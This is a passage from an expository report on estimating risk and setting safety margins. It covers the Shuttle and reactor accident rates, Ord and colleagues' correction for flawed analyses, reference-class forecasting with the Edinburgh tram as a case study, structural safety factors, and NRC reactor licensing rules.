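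Benjamin and colleagues trace the excess to causes the calculation did not include. They say that Three Mile Island was largely due to poor control-room instruments, which the study had not allowed for. Operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. That leaves Fukushima as the only accident from a known risk, which gives a rate of 1 in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's figure. One accident can't show that the rest of the calculation was right, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some would say analysts had underestimated the risk of Fukushima too. But their account fits the Shuttle evidence, in which much of the error came from human mistakes that the models left out.

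In a shorter version of their paper (2014), Benjamin and colleagues conclude that unknown or underappreciated risks are commonly four or five times as large as the known ones, so the total risk is five or six times the calculated risk. The ratio varies with the project. For the early flights of the American Delta rocket, which engineers developed from an existing design, the unknown or underappreciated risks were about as large as the known ones or smaller. For the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers built in a great hurry, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. These ratios are rough guides, because most of the data come from spaceflight and the ratio suggested for each kind of project often rests on a single rocket programme.

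New designs deserve extra caution because they fail more often. Among rocket systems that first flew between 1957 and 1997, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with 7 per cent of all launches. An analyst who uses the record of mature rockets to estimate the risk of a new one will therefore be too optimistic, even if the record is accurate.

### Error bars in physics

Shuttle managers and reactor builders had reasons to want low estimates of the chance of failure. Physicists who measure a constant of nature, such as the speed of light, have much less reason to mislead anyone. They publish a value with an error bar, the range they think probably contains the true value. Later, more precise measurements show how accurate that range was.

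In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined past measurements and recommended values of these constants. The reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors, much as people are overconfident in psychological experiments. Estimating how large an undetected error might be always takes some subjective judgement, even in a precise experiment.

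Agreement between experts doesn't necessarily protect against overconfidence. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value about 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. Physicists may look harder for mistakes when their result differs from everyone else's, and stop looking when it agrees. Particle physicists have learned to distrust their own error ranges, and normally announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce the result less than one time in a million.

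Experts' errors in estimating constants show that they can be overconfident without being optimistic or wanting a particular answer, because a higher value of a constant is neither better nor worse than a lower one. A safety analyst may be overconfident in the same way, and when her central estimate is a very small probability, the true probability can be much higher but only slightly lower.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

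A correction factor of five might be reasonable when the calculated risk is 1 in 50. It makes little sense for a calculated risk of one in a billion, where a flaw in the analysis is the greater worry. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, the paper on the Large Hadron Collider that Sandberg later described, write the total risk, with X for the catastrophe and A for a sound analysis, as

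P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The analysis gives only P(X|A), the risk if it is sound, and not P(X|not A), the risk if it is flawed. Readers who treat the published figure as the actual risk are assuming that P(not A), the chance of a flaw, is zero.

Suppose that the calculated risk is one in a million, that there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed, and that the risk is 1 per cent if it is. The total is

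0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. The estimate has risen a hundredfold, and about 99 per cent of the revised risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

This is a large correction, but the result is still a probability that a planner can weigh like any other. If the accident would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths rises from 0.1 to 10, which would justify spending more on prevention, though not an unlimited amount. Even if she assumed that a flawed analysis always meant catastrophe, the total probability of catastrophe would be about 1 per cent. Under a worst-case assumption, she would plan for the catastrophe whatever these numbers were.

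Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake in the analysis could, in general, mean that the true risk is lower, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, there is almost no room below it. They also allow for the possibility that their own method is wrong. In the example above, if there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is misguided and the original figure should stand, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about one in 90,000, which is still eleven times the calculated risk.

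The formula also shows that a little doubt would have undermined management's figure for the Shuttle. Suppose a manager was 90 per cent confident in the calculation that gave 1 in 100,000, and would otherwise have relied on the record of solid rockets, which implied about 1 in 25. His overall estimate should have been about 1 in 250.

### Choosing the two added numbers

The formula gives a reliable estimate only if the values for P(not A) and P(X|not A) are reliable. P(not A), the probability that the analysis is flawed, is easier to support with evidence, because many other analyses have turned out to be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

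Calculation errors are more common. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time when giving drugs. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of statistical results contained errors, but most of those came from rounding or copying. A wrong last digit would rarely make a safe experiment dangerous, so 11 per cent would be too high a value for P(not A).

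An analyst can also estimate the chance of an error in a safety argument by counting its steps. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. Counting steps works best for arithmetic errors, and may miss a mistaken model or a gap in the underlying theory. A mistaken model led American designers to expect a nuclear test in 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, when it yielded 15. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low because nobody yet knew about heating from radioactivity.

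Evidence like this makes 1 per cent a plausible value of P(not A) for an ordinary analysis, and it makes some published claims of safety hard to believe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider spoke at a conference in Oxford of a disaster probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics may well imply such a figure, but no one has a track record of reasoning reliable enough to justify that much confidence in the physics.

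P(X|not A) is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of its value for the collider. One approach is to use the probability we would have assigned without the analysis. For a new rocket, we can base this on the failure rate of earlier rockets. There is no such rate for an accident that has never happened, so the estimate depends mostly on judgement.

A flaw in a safety argument is not always a sign of danger. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. After repairing the argument, the researchers concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier bound.

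When no good estimate of a probability exists, we can ask how small it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, supposing that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that might kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They found no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. The limit of 1,000 deaths was only an illustration, but the method shows what a defender of the experiment has to argue.

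A second, independent analysis can also reduce the correction. If two analyses each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed in only 1 case in 10,000. With the other numbers from the first example unchanged, the total risk falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in a million. But real analyses often share data or theories, so their flaws may well coincide.

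Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe do not start from a tiny probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Challenger launch and notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Doubt about the analysis can therefore lower the estimate as well as raise it. Suppose a researcher calculates a 10 per cent risk but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her reasoning is unsound. If she would put the risk at 50 per cent without that reasoning, her overall estimate rises to 22 per cent; if she would put it at 1 per cent, her estimate falls to about 7 per cent.

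Ben Garfinkel, a researcher writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that some people who worry about AI seem to start with a risk estimate near 50 per cent and ask for evidence to lower it, while he and others start low and need arguments to raise it. He adds that risks that are hard to analyse may remain worrying mainly because nobody can study them well enough to rule them out. If so, a developer who calculates a very small risk for a new AI system should raise that estimate sharply, but a researcher who already puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent can't assume that her own fallibility is a reason to raise hers.

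## Correcting an estimate from past errors

Daniel Kahneman was once on a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long they expected the work to take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared. About 40 per cent of those he could remember had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He thought this team was, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

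*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) uses this story to introduce reference-class forecasting, which corrects an estimate by the distribution of past errors in its reference class. The expert knew how the other teams had done when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he didn't use that knowledge until a colleague asked about them. In reference-class forecasting, forecasters ask that question routinely and use the answer to calculate a corrected estimate.

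### A worked example

Suppose that a council wants to build a library, and its architect estimates the cost at £16 million. The council first has to choose a reference class, which should be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. It finds ten libraries that similar councils have completed. For each one it looks up the estimate at the time of the decision to build and the final cost, removes inflation, and divides the second figure by the first. These invented results run from the best to the worst:

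| Library | Estimate (£m) | Final cost (£m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| B | 20 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| C | 8 | 8.4 | 1.05 |
| D | 15 | 16.5 | 1.10 |
| E | 12 | 14.4 | 1.20 |
| F | 30 | 37.5 | 1.25 |
| G | 10 | 13.5 | 1.35 |
| H | 25 | 37.5 | 1.50 |
| I | 14 | 25.2 | 1.80 |
| J | 20 | 56.0 | 2.80 |

The council then decides what chance of an overrun it will accept. If it accepts an even chance, it takes the midpoint between the fifth and sixth ratios, 1.225, and adds 22.5 per cent to its estimate, for a budget of £19.6 million (the P50). If it accepts only a one-in-five chance, it takes the eighth ratio, 1.50, for a budget of £24 million (the P80). The average ratio is 1.40, well above the P50 ratio, mostly because of Library J.

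The P80 does not show how bad the remaining cases are. The new library would cost £28.8 million if it overran by the same percentage as Library I, and £44.8 million if it overran by the same percentage as Library J. The P80 would still be £24 million even if Library J had cost ten times its estimate.

Ten projects are also too few to give the percentiles accurately. If the new library is comparable to the other ten, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when all are ranked. Three of those places are above 1.50, so the chance of exceeding £24 million is 3/11, or 27 per cent. To bring that chance below 20 per cent, the council would have to use Library I's ratio and budget £28.8 million. With a hundred past projects, this discrepancy almost disappears. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects.

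The council never asks what might go wrong with its own library. Flyvbjerg would let it use a smaller uplift only if the council had evidence that its estimators were significantly better than those who worked on the other ten.

According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the method moves the planner's best guess towards the average of the reference class and widens the range around it to match the class. This corrects a best guess that is too low and a range that is too narrow. It doesn't reliably correct for extreme events, and Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss outcomes worse than any in the record.

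### Uplifts in British guidance

The UK government was the first in Europe to require this method for transport projects. It began with cruder figures from a 2002 review for the Treasury, in which the consultants Mott MacDonald examined 50 completed public projects. For "non-standard" civil engineering, a category with 13 projects, the review gave an upper uplift of 66 per cent and a lower one of 6 per cent. Planners could start at the upper figure and move towards the lower one by showing that they were managing the risks. The Treasury adopted this approach in the 2003 edition of the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending.

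In 2004 the Department for Transport published uplifts based on full distributions of past overruns, which Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had compiled:

| Project type | Projects in the class | P50 uplift | P80 uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail, including trams | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

To limit the chance of an overrun to 10 per cent, the uplift added to the estimate was 45 per cent for roads and 68 per cent for rail. The owner of a railway estimated at £4 billion would add £1.6 billion for an even chance of staying within budget and £2.7 billion for a 90 per cent chance.

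Under the department's 2004 guidance, planners could reduce these uplifts only if they had firm evidence. For later stages, the guidance included a simple rule of cutting the uplift in proportion to the money already spent. In 2006 the department replaced this rule with fixed uplifts for each stage of a rail project, falling from 66 per cent at the start to 40 per cent when planners chose between options and 6 per cent when they developed the design. For the later stages, planners first had to add the average cost of the risks they had identified.

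Flyvbjerg and Budzier think 6 per cent is too low and that the data do not support it. The department took the figure from Mott MacDonald's lower bound, which was a target for well-managed projects, and used it as an assumption. Flyvbjerg is criticising guidance that replaced his own, but the objection doesn't depend on his authority. The 40 per cent figure also came from projects whose owners had reached the final decision to build, but the new guidance applied it to an earlier stage, when estimates are usually worse.

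The department still used the same data in its December 2015 guidance. Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared the data with a larger and newer set of rail projects and found that the P40 had fallen and the P80 had risen. A planner who followed the guidance and wanted an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget would therefore have set aside too little.

In *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of the method, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report that the Treasury's 2022 Green Book still allowed the uplift to be reduced for good risk management. They object that the Treasury doesn't specify how much risk management is enough, or how much it should reduce the uplift.

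### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the 2004 uplifts was for a tram line in Edinburgh. In October that year, the consultants Arup reviewed the Line 2 plans for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a council-owned company called tie, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 per cent for contingency and optimism bias, making about £320 million. Using the rail uplifts, Arup calculated a P50 of £357 million and a P80 of £400 million. Arup thought even these figures were probably too low because the project was at an early stage.

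The £400 million can't be compared with a final cost, because the city built a different line, from the airport towards Newhaven. But tie had seen the warning, and the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry (2023), a public inquiry under Lord Hardie, examined how tie later treated the uplifts.

In a 2005 draft business case, the company tie classified the Edinburgh tram as "standard" civil engineering, which carried an uplift of 44 per cent on the base cost. Mott MacDonald's evidence for that category consisted of three road schemes. The available funding was 54 per cent above the base cost, so the project appeared affordable. Either the 66 per cent uplift for non-standard projects or the 57 per cent P80 uplift for rail would have exceeded the funding. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*, tie's risk manager said that the non-standard uplift "would just compromise the deliverability of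 the system" or alarm the funders. The company then cut the uplift from 44 to 24 per cent because it judged that it was managing its risks well.

By the final business case of December 2007, tie had dropped the uplift. It relied instead on a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many imaginary versions of a project by drawing at random which risks occur and what they cost. tie used the results to set what it called a P90 (90th percentile) allowance of about £49 million, which brought the total to £498 million. It argued that using such a high percentile was stricter than the official method of adding 6 per cent to the average result.

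Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this using tie's own figures for the whole network. The official method required £72.6 million, while tie's P90 was £51.6 million. Taking the ninetieth percentile could not have removed the bias anyway, because tie's staff had estimated the simulation's probabilities and costs using their own judgement. If they were too hopeful about each risk, the result would be too low.

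The tram opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and ran only as far as York Place in the city centre. The table compares the estimates with the costs, applying the 2004 rail uplifts to the base estimate of 2007:

| Figure | £ million |
|---|---|
| Base estimate, airport to Newhaven | 449 |
| Estimate with tie's "P90" risk allowance | 498 |
| Funding available | 545 |
| Base estimate plus 40% (P50) | 629 |
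| Base estimate plus 57% (P80) | 705 |
| Base estimate plus 68% (P90) | 754 |
| Council's reported cost of the shortened line | 777 |
| Base estimate plus 80% (P95) | 808 |
| Inquiry's best estimate for the shortened line | 836 |
| Whole line, with the extension to Newhaven at its 2019 estimate | 1,043 |

The shortened line cost more than the P80 estimate for the whole line, but this comparison exaggerates the overrun in some respects. The final costs include inflation, which the uplifts exclude, and the inquiry also counted items such as interest and compensation to businesses. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52 per cent after adjusting for inflation. This is just within the P80 uplift of 57 per cent, although the city had paid for a shorter line than it had planned.

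If the council had budgeted the P80 figure of £705 million, it would still have had about a one-in-five chance of needing more. The cost of a single tram project therefore cannot show whether the uplift was right. Some overruns are also far larger than any of these percentages. Among 63 light-rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's database, 6 per cent overran by 143 per cent or more.

The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry suspected that councillors had not understood this. They had heard about 90 per cent confidence and a "fixed-price" contract, and could easily have thought the budget was the most the project could cost. The inquiry did not criticise tie for choosing the P90 or for how it compiled its list of risks. But it had the impression that tie wanted to avoid an uplift because it would raise the estimated cost.

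The missing uplift did not cause the overrun. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* blames tie's failure to follow its own strategy, which was to complete the design and move the underground pipes and cables before building began. When tie signed the main contract in May 2008, it had done neither, and under that contract the city had to pay for many of the resulting changes. Moving the pipes and cables alone went about £50 million over budget, roughly the risk allowance for the whole project.

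An uplift would not have got the design finished on time, but it would have shown the council in 2005 that the funding might not be enough. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the inquiry recommended that future promoters delay such contracts until the design is ready or write a new business case. For the extension to Newhaven, the council did include an allowance for optimism bias, which The Herald put at £50 million.

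### Tests of accuracy

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference-class forecasting and found mixed but generally positive results. Bayram and Al-Jibouri ran one of the larger tests, on 420 public buildings in Turkey. The method gave the most accurate forecasts before the architects had designed a building, but statistical models based on the detailed estimates did better afterwards. Reference-class forecasting seems most useful when planners know little about the project, which is also when they have to decide whether to start.

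Batselier and Vanhoucke compared forecasts for 23 completed construction projects. Reference-class forecasting was more accurate than Monte Carlo simulation and than earned value management, which forecasts the final cost from spending and progress so far. But in their study of a single project, reference-class forecasting did better only when the past projects were similar enough. Park also found an advantage over Monte Carlo simulation in 107 British and American projects. This evidence is weaker because the British projects used one method and the American projects the other, so differences between the countries could explain the result.

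Other researchers found little or no benefit. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need for the method there, possibly because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Lordan-Perret and colleagues applied it to the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants and found that traditional estimates could do better at moderate levels of confidence, while the reference class tended to do better at high ones. Themsen followed one large Danish public project and found that the method did not improve its estimates. He attributed the lack of improvement to the politics of producing them.

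A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to better decisions. Jenkins and colleagues applied the method to 57 hydroelectric dams that the World Bank had financed. The corrected estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. Overall, the Bank's dams would have performed no better economically. A planner who keeps raising the uplift to protect against bad projects will reject more and more good ones.

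Many of these tests apply uplifts to finished projects, so they show whether an uplift would have made the estimate more accurate, but not how planners would react if they expected one. Prater and colleagues also found in 2017 that nobody outside engineering had tested the method in a statistically validated experiment. Anyone who applies it to a research programme is therefore relying on evidence from construction.

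### Objections to the reference class

Choosing the reference class is the step that leaves the most room for judgement. Suppose libraries F, H, I and J in the worked example were in city centres, and the new one will be too. If the council uses only those four, the P50 uplift rises from 22.5 to 65 per cent. The P80 uplift becomes 180 per cent, the largest overrun of the four, because a fifth library would have exactly a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. The narrower class may be more relevant, or location may have had nothing to do with the overruns, and four libraries are too few to tell.

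Servranckx and colleagues found the same trade-off in a study of 52 projects. Forecasts became more accurate when the past projects shared more characteristics with the new one, but each extra requirement left fewer projects and made the results less reliable. The choice of past projects can also be self-serving, as when tie grouped a tram with roads.

Defenders reply that planners can use statistics to decide which projects belong together. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that light-rail overruns were statistically similar to those of other rail projects, so limiting the class to light rail would have excluded useful information. Lovallo and colleagues propose keeping a broad class but giving more weight to the most similar cases. Both methods reduce the problem, but someone still has to decide which similarities count. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest having different managers choose a class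 from the same data to test how much their choices vary, and recommend that organisations set clear criteria for including projects.

The data may also be poor, even if the class is right. Some kinds of project are rare, and private companies may refuse to reveal their overruns to competitors. The usual reply is that planners can start with a small sample and add to it, and that an imperfect record is better than none. This is convincing for a P50 but much less so for the extremes. In the British class of 46 rail projects, for example, the P95 depends on the worst two or three.

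Planners often object that their project is unique, but Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the organisation, because bias is likely to be greatest there. Edinburgh, for example, had not built a modern tram line before, but its project could be compared with other cities' lines. He concedes that finding a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technology. For fusion power plants, which nobody has built yet, Brown and colleagues recommend using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Planners can get an estimate this way, but they can't check whether novelty and complexity are the right features to match until several fusion plants exist. An AI safety researcher would have the same difficulty.

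Love, Pinto and other critics also argue that a record can measure familiar risks but not "unknown unknowns", events that nobody has thought of. Defenders can reply that many past overruns came from events nobody foresaw, so the ratios already include their cost. That is a good answer as long as future surprises are about as frequent and expensive as past ones.

### When planners expect the uplift

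Both the estimate and the project can change once people know about the uplift. Suppose that bridges of a certain kind really cost £100 million and planners usually estimate £80 million. The record then supports an uplift of 25 per cent, which corrects the estimate to £100 million. But a planner who needs the corrected figure to be £80 million to win approval can submit £64 million. If all planners do this, the recorded ratios of cost to estimate rise to about 1.56, and the treasury increases the uplift to 56 per cent. The planners then submit £51 million. Because the treasury is always correcting for the previous round of estimates, the approved budget stays at £80 million.

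*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) defends the method by arguing that it uses the real outcomes of past projects, which are harder to manipulate than estimates for the current one. The ratios are harder to manipulate, but the uplift still multiplies a submitted estimate, which can be manipulated. The curriculum expert avoided this weakness by giving an answer in years, without using his team's estimate. Similarly, a council could forecast the cost of a library from the cost per square metre of finished libraries. Submitting a low estimate would then have no effect on the forecast, but the council would also lose any real information in the estimate. The thesis students' forecasts, for instance, were too early but still predicted fairly well who would take longest.

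Flyvbjerg and his colleagues recommended outside checks and penalties in 2002, and he also wants promoters to bear the full risk of their forecasts. Cantarelli and colleagues also propose that one team make the estimate and another apply the uplift. A separate team can spot a suspiciously low estimate by comparing it with similar projects, but the problem would go unnoticed if the team only added a fixed percentage.

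The other problem is that a larger budget can raise the cost. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that "if the money is there, it's going to be spent". He suggested making the reserve hard to draw on, as the UK government does for its major projects, or having contractors share any savings and any overrun. Lord Hardie thought public bodies were short-sighted to resist such contracts.

Cantarelli and colleagues worry that funders might refuse the full uplift but accept 20 or 30 per cent as a political compromise. That might be too little to cover the likely overrun, yet enough to encourage people to ask for extras. It would also make the method harder to test, because a project that finishes exactly on its increased budget may have had an accurate forecast or may have spent whatever it was given.

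## How engineers set safety margins

Unlike a budget overrun on a railway, which a city can usually cover by finding more money, a bridge collapse can't be undone. Engineers therefore put most of their caution into the design, before anyone uses the structure.

The simplest way to set a safety margin is to use a safety factor, the strength of a part divided by the load its designer expects it to carry. If a crane cable breaks at 10 tonnes and the heaviest planned load is 2 tonnes, its safety factor is 5. An engineer who wants the same factor for a 3-tonne load needs a cable that breaks at 15 tonnes. Toxicologists may divide a result obtained in mice, for example, by a safety factor to get a dose they consider reasonable for people. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* compares such methods to the advice that drivers stay three seconds behind the car in front, which a driver can follow without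 knowing the probability of a crash.

A safety factor is simple, but the same factor can go with very different risks. Suppose a crane's loads average 10 tonnes and its cables break at 20 tonnes on average, which gives a safety factor of 2. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne for the loads and 2 tonnes for the cables. The difference between strength and load then averages 10 tonnes, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 tonnes. A cable breaks if the difference falls below zero, which is about 4.5 standard deviations below its average. For a cable and a load picked at random, the chance of this is about 1 in 260,000.

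A cheaper supplier's cables also break at 20 tonnes on average, but their strength varies twice as much. The safety factor is still 2, yet the chance of failure is now about 1 in 130.

### Partial factors

European building codes reduce this problem by treating load and strength separately. Under EN 1990, which sets out the basis of structural design, the engineer starts with a cautious value for each. For wind or snow, this is normally a load with only a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any given year. For a material, it is usually a strength that 95 per cent of the material reaches. The engineer then multiplies the load by one partial factor and divides the strength by another. The design passes if the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load.

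Suppose that a short concrete column has to support 400 kilonewtons of building and 200 kilonewtons of people and furniture. (A kilonewton is the weight of about 100 kilograms.) The usual factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, so the design load is

1.35 × 400 + 1.5 × 200 = 840 kilonewtons.

Engineers divide the cautious value for the concrete's strength, 30 newtons per square millimetre, by a partial factor of 1.5 to get 20. Ignoring buckling and any steel reinforcement, the column therefore needs an area of 42,000 square millimetres, a square about 20.5 centimetres on each side. If the concrete had exactly its cautious strength, the column would carry 1,260 kilonewtons, or 2.1 times the original load of 600. Concrete of this grade averages about 38 newtons per square millimetre, so a typical column would carry about 2.7 times the load.

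Engineers use separate safety factors so they can be more cautious where they know less. A building's own weight is easier to predict than the number of people who will crowd into a room, so it gets a smaller factor. Steel bars vary less than concrete, so engineers usually divide their strength by only 1.15.

The committees that write such codes try to choose factors that give typical designs a target reliability. For ordinary buildings, the target in EN 1990 corresponds to about a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure over 50 years. By using these factors, an engineer can aim for the target without calculating the probability of failure. But the same factors are used for many kinds of structure, so some buildings will be safer than the target and others less safe.

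*Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so engineers generally don't learn how much more load they could have carried. A code that is far too cautious may therefore leave the same long record of standing buildings as one that is only just cautious enough. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century* describes a project in Munich to find "hidden safety", the extra strength that results when code writers simplify a calculation and err on the safe side.

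### Why aircraft use only 1.5

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires large aircraft to withstand the limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5. This factor is low compared with the crane cable's 5, but the limit load is already the largest load that the designer expects in service. Airliners normally have to withstand a manoeuvre that makes them 2.5 times as heavy as in level flight, so their wings must hold 3.75 times the load of level flight. If the failure of one part would destroy the structure, the manufacturer must also assume that the part's material is only as strong as a value that at least 99 per cent of the material should exceed.

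The main argument against a larger safety factor for aircraft is weight. If strength rises in proportion to weight, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 would increase 10 tonnes of wing structure to 13.3 tonnes. The aircraft would carry fewer passengers or burn more fuel on every flight, whereas the owner of a bridge pays for extra steel only once. The added weight would also put further load on the wings.

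A small factor is also easier to defend when the loads are well known. The same rules require manufacturers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight, unless they can show their methods are reliable. The margin has to be larger when less is known. Rules for smaller aircraft in the Code of Federal Regulations require a special factor for parts that are likely to deteriorate before replacement, or whose strength is uncertain or varies with manufacturing. If several special factors apply to a part, the manufacturer uses the highest one rather than multiplying them together.

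### What a margin covers

A safety margin partly covers ordinary variation between parts, which an engineer can measure by breaking a few hundred cables. She may also be wrong about how a part behaves, for instance because her formula was tested only on small beams. Or the part may fail in a way nobody has thought of. Extra strength can help in all of these cases, but she can calculate how much to add only for the variation she has measured.

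Philosophers of engineering distinguish risk, where we know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we don't. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles that engineers use and found that this distinction helps to explain them. Safety reserves, which include safety factors, are one group of these principles. Engineers also remove hazards from a design, arrange for parts to fail harmlessly and give operators procedures to follow.

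Many engineers now use probabilistic risk assessment, the method NASA used for its later Shuttle estimates, to decide how much protection a system needs. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, ask whether it could replace safety factors completely. The case for it is good where data are plentiful. Calculating probabilities would have revealed the difference between the two cable suppliers, and it can show which of several improvements would reduce the risk most.

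Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers need both probabilistic risk assessment and safety factors. In most applications, too much is uncertain for an assessment to give an objective probability of failure, and engineers need safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability. The history of the Shuttle and of nuclear reactors supports this conclusion, because analysts there left some risks out of their models. A safety factor, such as a thicker cable, gives some protection even against causes of failure that nobody anticipated.

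A safety margin protects against a cause of failure only if that cause acts through load or strength. Doubling the strength of a cable doesn't help if the crane operator attaches the hook wrongly. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest risk to public safety, and that too much attention to partial factors obscures this. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, observes that a probabilistic method should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on other safeguards, such as designing robust structures.

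Having one safeguard is also a poor reason to neglect another. *Safe Design* gives the example of the *Titanic*, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats.

### From pessimistic models to best estimates in reactor licensing

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, the cooling water escapes and the fuel can overheat. An emergency system then has to pump in more water and keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 °F, or about 1,200 °C. The owner can't test this by breaking a large pipe in a working reactor, so they have to show by calculation that the tubes would stay below the limit.

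In the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required owners to use deliberately pessimistic models for this. The requirements are still in force as an option, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*. An owner who uses them must assume, among other things, that:

- the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for errors in the instruments;
- radioactive decay in the fuel produces 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 standard predicts;
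- breaks of many sizes can occur, up to a complete break of the largest pipe;
- the emergency system has suffered its most damaging single failure.

These worst-case assumptions have limits. The owner has to assume one failure in the emergency system, for example, but not two. Some of the allowances also have a known purpose and can be reduced when less allowance is needed. An owner can now assume less than 1.02 times the licensed power if it shows that the lower figure still covers the instrument error.

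In 1988 the NRC began to allow a second method (Federal Register, 1988). A reactor's owner could make a realistic calculation, estimate its uncertainty and show that the reactor would very probably stay within the limits. Years of research had found that fuel temperatures in such an accident would be much lower than the pessimistic models predicted. The NRC argued that the old rule restricted some reactors unnecessarily and used up money and staff that could do more for safety elsewhere. It estimated that a 5 per cent increase in power would be worth between 18 and 127 million dollars per plant.

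Safety was also a reason for realism. A pessimistic model doesn't predict what would happen in an accident, so it can lead to worse designs and operating procedures. At Three Mile Island in 1979, cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, which is more like a small pipe break than a large one. Afterward, the industry had to make its models of small breaks more realistic, because they were more likely than large ones.

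One critic told the NRC that the change was illegal because its only justification was saving money, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that margins should shrink as knowledge improves. It acknowledged that owners might reduce the capacity of their emergency systems and that, at higher power, slightly more radioactive material could escape in a meltdown. But it considered the added risk negligible, mainly because a large pipe break was so unlikely. That argument depends on the estimated frequency of large breaks, and changing the temperature calculation cannot test that estimate.

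One of the formulas approved for the pessimistic models, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, was itself too optimistic, because it overestimated how well the fuel would cool under certain conditions. The NRC stopped approving it for new models but let owners keep using it in existing ones, because comparisons with realistic calculations showed that those models were still very cautious overall. Owners would have to stop using it where it overestimated cooling if later changes lowered a model's calculated temperature by 50 °F or more. A large overall margin can therefore make it acceptable to leave a known mistake in place, at least if someone has checked the margin independently.

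### The 95/95 criterion

The 1988 rule required a "high level of probability" that a reactor would stay within the limits, and the NRC accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. Analysts commonly use the 95/95 criterion, which requires 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of the possible results are below the limit.

They can meet it with only 59 runs of the model. An analyst gives each uncertain input, such as the decay heat, a range of values and a probability distribution. For each run, she draws a random value for every input and records the highest fuel temperature. She then compares the highest temperature from all the runs with the limit.

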